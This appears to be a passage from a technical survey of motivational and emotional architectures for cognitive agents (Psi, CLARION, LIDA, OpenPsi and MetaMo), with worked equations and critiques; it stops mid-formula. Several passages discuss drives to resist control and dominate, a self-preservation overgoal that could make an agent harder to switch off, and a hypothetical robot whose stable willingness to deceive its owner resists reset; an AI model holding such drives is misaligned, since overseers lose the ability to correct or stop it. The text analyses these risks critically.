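In Bach's account, modulators provide the general affective state, and an appraisal attaches this state to an object. In the 2019 version, *status* is an agent's position in a hierarchy and *esteem* is the value others place on the agent. Envy involves a difference in status that no difference in esteem justifies. Guilt results when an agent finds that its own status and esteem do not match, and shame can arise when an event lowers others' esteem for it. Emotion words are then categories for describing the agent's state, so the programmer does not have to build a component for each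 emotion.

Bach and his co-workers describe 32 emotions in this way, using 21 dimensions. Only three of these are modulators: valence (how good or bad the situation is), arousal, and dominance (how far the agent is in control). Many of the others concern relationships, such as the agent's own status or its sympathy for another agent. This approach therefore needs no emotion module, but social emotions depend largely on appraisals, so the claim that emotions are modulator settings fits anger much better than envy.

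A critic might also object that a low resolution level and a high boiler pressure don't amount to feeling angry. Under Psi theory, modulation alone is indeed not enough, and the agent would also need to reflect on its own state. The MicroPsi agents of 2019 can't do this because they have no model of themselves.

### People and Psi agents on the same island

In *„Insel“*, Detje explains that both people and Psi had to be able to play the island game, so that researchers could compare how they solve problems. A person steers the robot remotely, whereas Psi is the robot when it plays. The human player has to keep the robot fed, watered and undamaged while collecting "nucleotides", which are fictional lumps of fuel. Bartl-Storck and Dörner (1998) had made a similar comparison with a different game in *Comparing the behaviour of PSI with human behaviour in the BioLab game*.

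Detje's *PSI plays "island"* reports an experiment in which 29 people played for an hour each and Psi completed 19 runs of 300 cycles. The experimenters paid the people according to how many nucleotides they collected.

| Mean (standard deviation) | Psi | People |
|---|---|---|
| Places visited, out of 45 | 29.4 (5.9) | 31.1 (7.3) |
| Nucleotides collected, out of 80 | 41.8 (17.7) | 39.0 (10.0) |
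| Objects approached | 150.0 (44.3) | 161.2 (28.9) |

The average scores are close, but Psi's results for nucleotides varied much more from run to run. The match also depends partly on equating 300 cycles with an hour, since Psi would probably have collected more in a longer run. Despite the similar scores, Psi played differently from the people. It changed places much more often and handled objects much less, while people preferred to investigate what was already in front of them.

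Dörner and Starker compared 20 people, who played for two hours, with 20 Psi agents. They gave the agents different "personalities" by varying settings such as how steeply arousal rises with a need. They recorded eight measures, including successful moves, places visited, breakdowns and nuggets found. The canonical correlation between people and agents was 0.88. This statistic weights the measures on each side to make the correlation as high as possible, which inflates the result, especially with eight measures and only 20 cases. Dörner and Starker don't explain how they matched agents with people.

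They then ran the same 20 agents with arousal and resolution level fixed at a medium value. The agents with variable modulators collected far more nuggets, handled many more objects successfully, broke down less often and visited fewer places. An earlier study by Katrin Hille, using a forerunner of Psi, also found that the "emotional" agents generally did better.

This experiment is better evidence for the theory than the correlation, because it changes part of the mechanism and measures the effect. It shows that adjusting arousal and resolution to the situation works better than leaving them at medium. It did not include agents fixed at the best constant values for the island, which might have done nearly as well as the agents that adjusted. The experiment tests whether the modulators are useful to an agent, not whether human emotions consist of them.

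### Social needs and conversation

The original steam engine agent lived alone and had no social needs. Detje's *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* describes adding a need for affiliation as part of a project with the University of Stuttgart on how social structures form in groups of agents. Dörner and colleagues expect this need to produce altruism when an agent can get signs of acceptance only by satisfying the needs of others, because it will then learn to satisfy them. Bach adds that such signs can motivate cooperation without material reward.

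In 2019, Bach and his co-workers extended MicroPsi for conversational agents. They added needs such as status and nurturing, which is a need to reduce another agent's suffering. They also made pleasure and pain build up and fade gradually, and let the agent react to events that it only expects. The pleasure from thinking about a good event is roughly

certainty × skill × reward / (1 + *k* · time until the event)

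where skill is the agent's chance of benefiting from the event and *k* sets how quickly distant events lose their effect. Suppose an agent is 90% certain of an opportunity to win praise in ten minutes, gives itself an even chance of succeeding, and values the praise at 0.8. With *k* at 0.1 per minute, the anticipation is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.18. For a bad event, one minus the skill replaces the skill, so an agent that is confident of coping feels less dread.

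To try out the model, Bach and his co-workers annotated videos of human actors with events such as a success, a rejection or a dropped goal. The program turned these annotations into a real-time display of twelve needs and the resulting modulators and emotions. They consider the results plausible but acknowledge that they don't show that the model is psychologically accurate. The program also relied on the annotators to interpret the events, which is one of the hardest parts of the task. An agent in a real conversation would have to recognise for itself that a pause or a joke was a rejection.

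### Kolonin and Krykov's model

Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, propose a similar design for AGI. They describe the psyche as an operating system and intelligence as the part of it that makes decisions to satisfy needs. Unlike Psi, their model can arrange needs in levels from basic to higher, for which they cite Maslow.

Each need has a long-term priority *x* and a current level of dissatisfaction *y*, and multiplying the two gives the agent's motivation to satisfy it. The main part of the reward is the weighted fall in dissatisfaction from one moment to the next:

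*r* = Σ *x*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ before − *y*ᵢ after)

Suppose charging has a priority of 2 and contact a priority of 1. A trip to the dock reduces dissatisfaction with charge from 0.5 to 0.2 but increases dissatisfaction with contact from 0.3 to 0.4. The reward is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The full model also rewards the agent for predicting events correctly and for saving energy.

If priorities stay constant, this part of the reward adds up to zero when a need runs down and is then restored. The total is not zero for a MicroPsi need whose gain is larger than its loss.

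Kolonin and Krykov tested a minimal version on a game in which an agent hits a ball against a wall. The agent had four needs: positive feedback for hitting the ball, avoidance of negative feedback for missing it, novelty, and events that matched its expectations. When the first two had equal priority, the agent learned more slowly, and under some conditions it could not learn the game at all. When positive feedback had higher priority than avoiding negative feedback, the agent learned under every condition. Kolonin and Krykov attribute the difference to punishment for misses, which discouraged the agent from trying new strategies.

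They call the results preliminary and give no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Kolonin had also reported the effect in an earlier version of the experiment. Still, the result suggests that an agent's priorities can determine whether it acquires a skill, as well as how it uses the skill.

### What the designer fixes and what the agent learns

*A Motivational System for Cognitive AI* (Bach, 2011) describes an agent that has a finite set of predefined drives and acquires its goals through reinforcement learning. The designer of a MicroPsi agent chooses the needs, their targets and weights, how quickly each need runs down, and how strongly it responds to good and bad events. The designer also sets the modulators' normal values and limits. The agent learns which situations satisfy which needs, how to reach those situations, and how likely it is to succeed.

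In *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014) criticise MicroPsi because its needs are all hard-wired. They try to generate motivations from the agent's body instead. However, a fixed list of needs makes it easier for a designer to know what an agent will care about.

Different fixed settings can also produce different personalities. Bach suggests that an agent will be neurotic if its competence and certainty run down quickly and failures and surprises reduce them sharply. An agent with the opposite settings will be calm and perhaps complacent. He planned to compare such agents with people on the same problems, but reports no results.

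In Kolonin and Krykov's model, the agent learns how useful and how likely each change of situation is. Its priorities can be built in, but they can also shift slowly with experience and social pressure. Such a shift would be motivation drift, and the designer's original list of priorities would then describe only how the agent started out.

The designer of a Psi agent can give it a fixed need for competence, but how the agent satisfies that need depends on what it has learned. According to Dörner and colleagues, any visible effect of one's own action can satisfy it. A person short of competence might write a poem or a computer program, but might also throw a teacup at the wall or wreck a telephone box.

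## CLARION and LIDA, two ways to tie drives and feelings to goals

CLARION and LIDA imitate human psychology, as Psi does, but link feelings to actions in other ways. Ron Sun's CLARION keeps motivation in a separate subsystem. LIDA, from Stan Franklin and his colleagues at the University of Memphis, attaches feelings to the things the agent perceives and remembers.

### Implicit drives and explicit goals

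CLARION has four subsystems. One chooses actions, one stores general knowledge, one handles motivation, and a metacognitive subsystem monitors and adjusts the other three. Each subsystem has two levels. The bottom level uses neural networks to hold implicit knowledge, which the agent cannot put into words. The top level holds explicit knowledge, such as rules. For example, a cyclist's sense of balance is implicit, while her knowledge that she must stop at a red light is explicit.

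In the motivational subsystem, drives are on the bottom level and goals are on the top. Hunger is a drive, and "find food" is a goal. Wilson, Helie and Sun write in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems* that many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time. Drives are also more diffuse than goals and harder to change. In their account, drives come first, and goals clarify and supplement them.

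Primary drives are innate. The low-level ones are mostly bodily, such as food, water, sleep, reproduction and avoiding physical danger. The high-level ones are mostly social: affiliation, dominance, achievement, autonomy, deference, similance (identifying with other people and imitating them), fairness, honour (following social norms and avoiding blame), nurturance, conservation (keeping things in order) and curiosity. An agent can also acquire *derived* drives, either by conditioning or from instructions. A household robot might develop a drive to polish if its owner always praised it for polishing the silver. The agent generally aims to satisfy its drives to a moderate level, which is closer to homeostasis than to maximisation.

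Sun based the list on earlier ones by psychologists such as Henry Murray and Steven Reiss. He concedes that the evidence supports several similar lists, not just his own.

He also argues that human-like drives would make machines easier to trust, because people can predict an agent better when they understand what motivates it. He supports this with argument rather than experiment, and two of the drives count against it. In CLARION, autonomy is a drive to resist control or influence by others, and dominance is a drive to have power over them. An owner might be able to predict what a robot with these drives will do and still be unable to make it stop. A designer could leave both out, but the robot's motives would then be less like those people know from experience.

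### How strong a drive is

The general equation for the strength of a drive is

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to the drive. The deficit is how far the agent is from satisfaction or, for many social drives, how sensitive it is by nature. The gain is a weight, and the baseline is the drive's strength when there is no stimulus.

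Wilson and colleagues give sample values, with a gain of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.20 for affiliation, and 0.40 and 0.10 for achievement. Suppose the household robot has mopped half the kitchen while its owner sits at the table. Her presence is a stimulus of 0.8 for affiliation, and the robot's deficit is 0.5. The half-mopped floor is a stimulus of 0.9 for achievement, with a deficit of 0.9. The two drives are then

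affiliation = 0.50 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.40

achievement = 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.10 = 0.424

The achievement drive is slightly stronger. If the owner leaves and the stimulus for affiliation falls to 0.1, the affiliation drive drops to 0.225, although the robot is just as short of company as before.

Multiplying the stimulus by the deficit makes the agent opportunistic, but it creates a problem for hunger. With no baseline, a starving agent would stop being hungry whenever there was no food in sight. Wilson and colleagues therefore use a different equation for food:

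food = 0.95 × the larger of (0.30 × deficit) and (stimulus × deficit)

At a deficit of 0.8, an agent with no food in view has a drive of 0.228. If food appears with a stimulus of 0.9, the drive triples to 0.684. In Psi, by contrast, seeing a hazelnut can make the agent more confident of eating, and so more likely to try, but does not make it hungrier.

### From several drives to one goal

The metacognitive subsystem chooses the goal. It scores each candidate by adding up the support from all the drives:

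goal strength = Σ relevance of the goal to the drive × drive strength

A goal's relevance to a drive depends on how well the goal has served that drive in the past. In this example, the robot has two candidate goals. Finishing the floor alone has a relevance of 0.9 to achievement and none to affiliation, so it scores 0.9 × 0.424 = 0.38. Asking the owner to help has a relevance of 0.6 to achievement and 0.7 to affiliation, so it scores 0.25 + 0.28 = 0.53, and the robot chooses it.

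Wilson and colleagues call this method *balance of interests* and prefer it to *winner-take-all*, in which the strongest drive alone determines the goal. Under winner-take-all, the robot would finish the floor by itself. Psi's selector would not select the compromise either, because it scores each need separately. CLARION gives the current goal a bonus to keep the agent from switching back and forth, much as Psi does with its selection threshold.

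In a later version of CLARION, the agent chooses its goal at random, and stronger goals are more likely to be chosen. The probability of each goal is proportional to e^(strength/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. With τ at 0.1, the robot would ask for help about 82% of the time and mop alone the other 18%.

Sun's group tested the effect of competing drives in a simulated society. Up to 120 agents searched a grid of 40,000 squares for food. An agent that found food worth 50 units of energy could keep it all or give 20 units to a common store, which helped agents close to starving. The agents had drives for food, reproduction and honour, and the researchers varied the gain, or weight, on each drive. Agents with relatively more weight on food generally lived longer. Where food was plentiful, a lower gain on honour also helped them survive. Where it was scarce, the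 gains made little difference, because an agent had to concentrate on food to survive at all. The researchers did not compare the agents with people.

### Monitoring and adjusting thought

Besides setting goals, the metacognitive subsystem produces the reward the agent learns from. It compares the current state with the goal and the active drives, then returns a yes-or-no result or a graded score. In Soar, programmers often write new reward rules for each task. CLARION can instead derive the reward from drives that stay the same across tasks, although the module that evaluates each state still needs rules or a trained network.

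The subsystem can also filter what the agent perceives, change its learning rate or switch its method of reasoning. Wilson and colleagues illustrate a switch in reasoning with a person who was asked whether Henry Kissinger, the American diplomat, was six foot six. He answered that he would have known if Kissinger were that tall, so Kissinger could not be. In their simulation, the metacognitive subsystem detects that ordinary reasoning has produced no strong conclusion and sets a new goal of reasoning from the lack of knowledge. The agent then answers no if it has a lot of knowledge about the topic, and gives no answer if it has little. People's answers in the original studies followed the same pattern.

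CLARION also has a setting, comparable to a modulator in Psi, for the balance between explicit rules and implicit habits. This balance depends on the strength of avoidance drives, which Sun's group equates with anxiety.

### Social anxiety and stereotypes

*A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (Wilson, Sun and Mathews, 2010) uses this mechanism to simulate an experiment by the psychologist Alan Lambert and his colleagues, in which 127 people had to decide whether a picture showed a gun or a tool. After 48 practice trials, the experimenters told one group that their answers would stay confidential and the other that they would have to share and discuss them. In each of the 384 test trials that followed, participants saw a Black or a white face for 200 milliseconds, then the object for 100, and had 550 milliseconds to press a button.

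Participants mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one, and mistook guns for tools less often. This pattern was stronger in the group that expected a discussion, whose members also reported more anxiety.

Lambert's team wanted to know whether anxiety strengthens the stereotype or weakens people's control over it. They measured *control* as the rate of correct answers when the stereotype matches the right answer, minus the rate of stereotyped errors when it doesn't. Someone who always follows the stereotype scores 1 − 1 = 0, and someone who makes no mistakes scores 1 − 0 = 1. Control averaged 0.60 in the private group and 0.53 in the public one. They also estimated *bias*, the chance of answering "gun" when control fails. After a Black face, bias was 0.56 in both groups, so anxiety seemed to reduce control without changing the stereotype.

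In the simulation, the only drive is honour. It depends on an agent's predisposition to anxiety, *x*, which ranges from 0 to 5:

private group: honour = tanh(0.12*x*)

public group: honour = tanh(0.36*x*)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The metacognitive subsystem then converts the drive *d* into a probability of using explicit rules:

control = −0.38*d*² + 0.20*d* + 0.58

This curve is an inverted U, so a little anxiety helps slightly and a lot does harm. For an agent with an *x* of 2.5, honour is 0.29 in the private group and 0.72 in the public one. Its control is therefore 0.61 in private and 0.53 in public.

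When an agent uses its explicit rules, it identifies the object by features such as shape. Otherwise, it relies on a neural network that Wilson and colleagues trained on 500,000 examples. In those examples, about 56% of the Black faces appeared with a gun, while white faces appeared with guns and tools about equally often. The researchers ran 128 agents, half in each group.

| | People | Simulated agents |
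|---|---|---|
| Tool mistaken for a gun, after a Black face | 24% | 24.7% |
| Tool mistaken for a gun, after a white face | 22% | 21.9% |
| Gun mistaken for a tool, after a Black face | 19% | 19.4% |
| Gun mistaken for a tool, after a white face | 21% | 22.3% |
| Control, private group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Control, public group | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The agents also matched the finding that a stronger bias went with more stereotyped errors, especially among people who were anxious and expected a discussion. In the model, this happens because anxious agents use the implicit network more often, so what the network has learned has more effect on their answers.

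Wilson and colleagues conclude that stereotyping is mostly an automatic response, which appears because people lose control and not because the habit gets stronger. Lambert's team had already proposed this, and the simulation adds a working mechanism that leads from a social motive, through anxiety, to a wrong answer.

### One cycle in LIDA

LIDA, short for Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent, grew out of a program that the US Navy commissioned to assign sailors to new posts. In *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues count about seventy-five published papers on it. LIDA draws on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which proposes that unconscious processes compete for attention and that the winning content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. In LIDA, "conscious" refers to this function and does not imply that the agent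 experiences anything.

A LIDA agent repeats the same cycle about ten times a second. Suppose the household robot is mopping when the neighbour's dog, which once knocked it down the stairs, comes in growling.

1. *Perception.* Feature detectors register a shape and a growl. Perceptual memory identifies a dog, and with the dog comes a feeling of fear.
2. *Understanding.* The dog enters a workspace, where it cues other memories, including the fall down the stairs. The agent combines them into a model of the current situation.
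3. *Attention.* Small programs called attention codelets pick out parts of this model. One brings forward the growling dog and another the wet floor. The two compete, and the fear helps the dog to win.
4. *Broadcast.* The dog, with the fear attached, goes out to the whole system. The agent's memories learn from it.
5. *Action selection.* Procedural memory proposes actions that suit the broadcast, such as backing away or calling the owner. These compete too, and feelings bias the choice.
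6. *Action.* Sensory-motor memory works out the movements, and the robot backs away.

The competition for attention exists because there are far too many possible combinations of percepts, memories and actions for an agent with limited resources to consider, as Franklin, Madl and colleagues point out in *LIDA*.

Feelings appear at several points in LIDA's cycle and play the role that drives play in CLARION. In a position paper, Franklin and Ramamurthy describe motivations as priming actions, values as the basis for choosing between motivations, and emotions as a common currency for values. This currency lets the robot weigh a growling dog against a clean floor, which otherwise have nothing in common.

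### From alarms to deliberation

In *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents*, McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) build feelings into LIDA's cycle as a range of mechanisms, from quick and simple to slow and complex. An *alarm* is an emergency reaction that bypasses the usual competition for attention. If the dog leaps, the robot can jerk its arm away before the leap has reached the broadcast. An appraisal takes in more of the situation, so the robot should be less afraid of a growling dog behind a closed glass door than of the same dog on the wet floor.

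*Appetence* (attraction to something) and *aversion* (the wish to avoid it) let the robot act on what it expects as well as on what is happening. After a few bad encounters with the dog, it might avoid the kitchen when the dog usually visits. Deliberation and planning are slower still, because the agent has to consider several options over many cycles, such as mopping at night or asking its owner to shut the dog out. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen extend this kind of model to moral choices, where an agent may need to think before it follows its first feeling.

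McCall tested a LIDA agent with a motivational system of this kind in a *reinforcer devaluation* experiment. In a typical version, an animal learns that pressing a lever brings food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. An animal that has learned that the lever brings food can stop pressing at once, while one that has learned only that pressing is good will keep going for a while. McCall's agent reproduced the experimental result, first learning which stimuli predicted reward and later revising what it had learned.

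Soar's learned rule about the blue jug fails at something similar, so the devaluation experiment is a useful test of whether an agent's motives change when its knowledge does. It mainly tests learned attraction and aversion, and has little bearing on alarms or deliberation.

### A frightened robot and a half-mopped floor

Fear affects a CLARION robot in the same kitchen through a single drive. Wilson, Helie and Sun's sample equation for danger replaces the deficit with certainty:

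danger = 0.98 × stimulus × certainty

If the growl is a stimulus of 0.9 and the robot is 70% certain of the threat, the danger drive is 0.62. Leaving the room has a relevance of 0.9 to danger, so it scores 0.56. Finishing the floor still scores 0.38, plus a bonus of, say, 0.1 for being the current goal. That total is 0.48, so the robot leaves. At 50% certainty, the danger drive would be 0.44 and leaving would score only 0.40, so the robot would go on mopping. Without the bonus, it would leave even at 50% certainty.

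A strong danger drive also pushes the robot from explicit rules towards habit. It might run for the door it always uses, even if the dog is standing in front of it. Meanwhile, the goal of finishing the floor can stay on a list, where its activation fades. Once the dog has gone and the danger drive has fallen, the drive for achievement can bring the goal back.

In LIDA, fear is attached to the dog and to the memories that the dog brings up. There is no general level of danger that the rest of the system can use. The robot returns to the floor only when the floor wins the competition for attention again, perhaps because the robot sees the bucket. An extension of LIDA adds long-term intentions, so a robot with it could return to the floor without such a reminder.

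The two designs also give the owner different ways to make the robot braver. In CLARION, she could lower the gain on danger, which would make the robot less afraid of dogs, stairs and fire. In LIDA, she could weaken the feeling attached to dogs without changing the fear of fire, but she would have to find every memory that carries the same fear, including the one of the stairs. These are inferences from the designs, not trial results.

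### What a good fit can show

The close match in the anxiety simulation is less impressive than it looks, because Wilson, Sun and Mathews used the human data to help build the model. They trained the network on the bias that Lambert's team had estimated from the participants. They gave the two groups different drive curves because anxiety had affected control mainly in the public group. They took the inverted U from Yerkes and Dodson's well-known 1908 finding, but do not explain how they chose its three constants.

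The model has at least seven adjustable settings: two for the drive, three for the control curve, one for the randomness of quick responses and one for the strength of the stereotype. The experiment produced eight average error rates, one for each combination of group, face and object. But all eight can be approximately calculated from four numbers, the control in each group and the bias after each kind of face. With control at 0.60 and bias at 0.56, for example, an agent mistakes tools for guns 0.40 × 0.56 = 22% of the time and guns for tools 0.40 × 0.44 = 18% of the time. A model with seven settings should easily match four numbers. The finding about anxious people with a strong bias is better evidence because it follows from the structure of the model and does not need its own setting.

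Even a perfect fit would not show that the motive was honour. The drive affects the agent's answers only by changing the agent's control, so Wilson and colleagues would have got the same numbers if they had labelled it "fear of danger" or "tiredness". The simulation supports the claim that something about the public setting reduces control, but the name of the drive comes from the modellers' interpretation of the experiment.

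Modellers can reasonably reply that a setting that has to work for twenty tasks can be adjusted much less freely than one that has to work for a single task. Franklin and colleagues argue that models of a single task do not generalise, so researchers should unify many findings in one framework and then test it. Sun's group has applied CLARION to skill learning, reasoning and performance under pressure. *The Effects of Performance Motivation* (Brooks, Wilson and Sun, 2012) also uses CLARION's mechanisms to explain how assigned goals affect people's performance in an air traffic control task.

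This reply works only if the settings carry over from task to task, and in the anxiety simulation only some did. The neural networks mostly used CLARION's default settings, but Wilson, Sun and Mathews replaced the general equation for drive strength with the tanh curves, which they considered a reasonable approximation for this experiment. So the simulation shares CLARION's structure more than its numerical settings.

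Newer evidence also suggests that stress does not affect all thinking in the same way. *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026) reports that stress impaired performance on particular tasks while processing efficiency stabilised, and none of the three models tested could fully explain this. Drugs that changed the availability of norepinephrine or cortisol, two stress hormones, did not alter the effects. CLARION could explain why only some tasks suffer, because falling back on habit harms performance only when the habit is wrong. However, CLARION would have to predict in advance which tasks suffer for this to count as a success.

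Lambert's experiment already contains data for a more direct test of the honour drive. The participants filled in a questionnaire on how motivated they were to control prejudiced reactions, but the simulated drive depends only on a participant's group and predisposition to anxiety. Wilson and colleagues could add the questionnaire scores to the drive, keep all their constants fixed, and see whether the model predicts which people made more stereotyped errors in public.

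## OpenPsi and MetaMo, a motivational system with a stability condition

Psi, CLARION and LIDA all let an agent's motives shift with its situation, but none guarantees that a small disturbance will have only small effects. Lian and Goertzel's 2025 MetaMo framework builds on OpenPsi and adds a mathematical condition that should guarantee this. A 2026 design applies both OpenPsi and MetaMo to agents that talk with people.

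### From OpenPsi to MetaMo

OpenPsi adapts Psi for OpenCog, an AGI framework that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has long worked on. An OpenPsi agent adjusts its modulators according to how novel and risky a situation is, how much effort it demands and whether it helps the agent's goals. For example, a household robot's arousal would rise if it met a growling dog, because the situation is both novel and risky.

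*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents a new version of OpenCog, redesigned mostly from scratch. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, the developer Zewdu reports moving OpenPsi's model of needs to MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. SingularityNET, where Goertzel works, released MetaMo in August 2025. PANews' *SingularityNET Launches MetaMo, an AGI Motivation System Framework* (2025) lists category theory, functional analysis and topology among MetaMo's ingredients, but its core is one state and one rule for updating that state.

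The state combines the agent's goals *G* with its modulators *M*:

*X* = *G* × *M*

For the household robot, *G* might record how important charging and clean floors are at the moment, and *M* its arousal and resolution level. In each cycle, the agent first works out what the situation means for its motives (appraisal, Ψ) and then chooses what to do about it (decision, *D*). The full update is

*F* = *D* ∘ Ψ

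which means "apply Ψ, then *D*". Keeping goals and modulators in a single state makes it possible to ask how far the whole motivational system moves in one cycle.

### Individuation and transcendence

MetaMo puts two *overgoals* above the agent's ordinary goals. *Individuation* favours self-preservation, a coherent identity, respect for safety limits and avoidance of destabilising change. *Transcendence* favours exploration, growth and openness to revision. Both act partly through the modulators, with individuation strengthening the cautious settings and transcendence the exploratory ones. According to *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026), an agent with only individuation would become rigid, and one with only transcendence would become reckless.

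A designer who strengthens individuation to make an agent respect its safety limits also strengthens the agent's self-preservation, which could make the agent harder to switch off.

The two overgoals come from Weaver's doctoral thesis on open-ended intelligence. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel argues that an open-ended intelligence would never set out to cover the universe with paperclips, because success would destroy the agent. He accepts that a machine with that goal might be possible, but would class it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence. The machine would be equally dangerous under either label. He also thinks it is generally impossible or infeasible to predict which goals an agent will seem to pursue after it transcends itself, so a designer who strengthens transcendence makes the agent somewhat less predictable.

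Goertzel's later essay *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems* adds a second axis that runs from acceptance to compassion, giving the agent four perspectives from which to evaluate each situation. He expects that an agent whose perspectives agreed closely would not want to manipulate people, and so would not need elaborate guardrails. He supports this with argument and toy simulations, which he calls existence proofs.

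### The contraction condition

MetaMo's stability condition is

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*) + ε, with *c* < 1

Here *x* and *y* are two possible motivational states, and *d* is the distance between them. Suppose two identical robots stand in the same kitchen, but one has just had a fright. The condition requires each cycle to shrink the gap between their states to a fraction *c* of its former size, with an allowance of ε.

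If the gap starts at *d*₀, it is at most *c* · *d*₀ + ε after one cycle. After two cycles it is at most *c*² · *d*₀ + *c* · ε + ε, and after *n* cycles it is at most

*cⁿ* · *d*₀ + ε(1 + *c* + *c*² + … + *cⁿ*⁻¹)

Since *c* is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − *c*). In the long run, the gap therefore cannot stay above

ε / (1 − *c*)

With *c* = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. If the fright put the two robots 0.6 apart, the gap is at most 0.53 after one cycle, 0.29 after ten and 0.254 after twenty.

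The strength of this guarantee depends on the numbers. If every goal and modulator runs from 0 to 1 and *d* is the largest difference in any of them, a bound of 0.25 still allows one robot to be noticeably more aroused than the other. The allowance also lets small gaps grow, since two states 0.01 apart can be 0.058 apart a cycle later. Raising *c* to 0.95 raises the bound to 1, the whole scale, so the condition no longer guarantees anything in the long run.

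The condition also compares two states in the same situation. It does not require two agents to stay close when they live in different homes or talk to different people. An agent could therefore satisfy it and still change a great deal under weeks of flattery from one user. The condition also limits only the distance between motives, so two agents with similar motives can still act differently. If the robot scores holding a ladder at 0.50 and leaving to charge at 0.49, a tiny difference in its state can reverse the choice.

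### A stable state can be a bad one

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how willing a robot is to deceive its owner. One design multiplies this number by 0.8 each cycle, and another multiplies it by 0.8 and then adds 0.2. Both designs satisfy the contraction condition with *c* = 0.8 and ε = 0, because the gap between any two starting points shrinks by a fifth per cycle. Starting from 0.5, the number falls to about 0.05 after ten cycles in the first design and rises to about 0.95 in the second. A robot that becomes honest and one that becomes a habitual liar can therefore be equally stable.

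Stability can even make the bad case harder to correct. If the owner of the second robot resets its willingness to deceive to zero, the value returns to 0.89 within ten cycles. She would have to change the update rule, because the contraction undoes any one-time change to the state.

*About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a Hyperon forum notice that links to the code, presents MetaMo as a way to ensure stability, adaptability and ethical alignment. The contraction condition concerns stability. Whether the agent is ethical depends on the goals, appraisals and decision rule that a designer puts into *F*.

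### A distressed student in ten stages

A conversational agent has no body to maintain, so Mikeda and Goertzel drop Psi's bodily needs and rely on social and cognitive ones, such as competence, nurturing, affinity (the quality of being with the other person) and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety bounds). The needs are homeostatic because an agent that tried to maximise nurturing forever would be a "pathological caretaker".

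They illustrate the design with CompanionAgent, which guides people through meditation and reflection. In their invented example, a student opens a session in distress.

1. *Perception.* The agent picks out signs of distress in the student's message and recalls recent sessions.
2. *Need estimation.* The pressure from nurturing, affinity and competence rises sharply, while legitimacy stays normal.
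3. *Modulation.* Arousal becomes high and the resolution level rises, so the agent is quick to respond but attends to detail. It also directs its attention outwards, to the student.
4. *Feeling.* The agent summarises its needs and modulators with a readable label, "concern".
5. *Appraisal.* It tags the situation as user distress and as an opening for emotional contact, and notes which needs are at stake.
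6. *Candidate generation.* It lists possible acts, such as mirroring the student's words, empathising, guiding the student's breathing, asking how intense the distress is, pointing to a resource or staying silent.
7. *Selection.* A fast method favours empathising at once. A slow method favours empathising and then guiding the breathing, and the agent chooses this.
8. *Execution.* Only now does the agent turn the act into words.
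9. *Evaluation and learning.* The student's reply indicates that nurturing, affinity and competence have all improved. The agent labels the outcome a success of its own making, something like relief, and becomes more likely to choose the same act in similar contexts.
10. *Governor.* The agent moves its motivational state part of the way towards the newly computed one.

Mikeda and Goertzel reserve "feeling" for the label that precedes the action, which lets an observer see what state the agent is in, and "emotion" for the evaluation that follows. The agent learns from this evaluation by comparing the actual change in its needs with the change it had expected.

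The agent chooses among named acts rather than sentences, so a log can record that it chose to empathise and which needs led it to do so. Silence is one of these acts, so a pause in the log can be a decision rather than a fault. An overseer would still have to read what the agent wrote, because "empathise" could cover a kind sentence or a manipulative one.

ResearchAgent, a second example, uses the same ten stages but gives more weight to competence, curiosity and reducing uncertainty. When a user asks for a summary of the literature on sleep and memory, the agent's main unmet need is certainty about what the user wants, so it asks a clarifying question before starting a long search.

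Setting the modulators before appraisal should let the same remark affect the agent differently in different states. But the student example suggests that the two steps are not fully separate. Nurturing rises at stage 2 because the student is distressed, but the agent doesn't tag the situation as distress until stage 5, so some of the appraisal must already have happened during perception.

The learning stage also has a weakness, because the agent uses the student's next message to judge whether it has helped. A student who types "thanks, I feel better" just to end the session would teach it that the breathing exercise worked.

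### Blending a fast choice with a slow one

The fast method responds to the most pressing need with little deliberation, and the slow one weighs each act against all the goals. The agent blends their preferences in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, where

λ = σ(α · urgency + β · arousal − γ · need for deliberation)

and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The need for deliberation rises with ambiguity, uncertainty and the risk of doing something illegitimate.

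Mikeda and Goertzel give no values for α, β and γ, so suppose they are 2, 1 and 3. With an urgency of 0.5, an arousal of 0.8 and a need for deliberation of 0.7, λ is 0.43. Suppose also that the fast method gives plain empathy 0.6 and the combined act 0.4, while the slow method gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The blend is 0.43 for plain empathy and 0.57 for the combined act, so the combined act ranks first, as in the example. If urgency and arousal both rise to 1 and the need for deliberation falls to 0.3, λ is 0.89 and plain empathy ranks first, by 0.57 to 0.43.

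### Scoring two actions

The slow method scores an act *a* as follows:

Score(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · (Πⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ)^(1/*p*ᵢ) · Πₖ (1 − *D*ᵢₖ)

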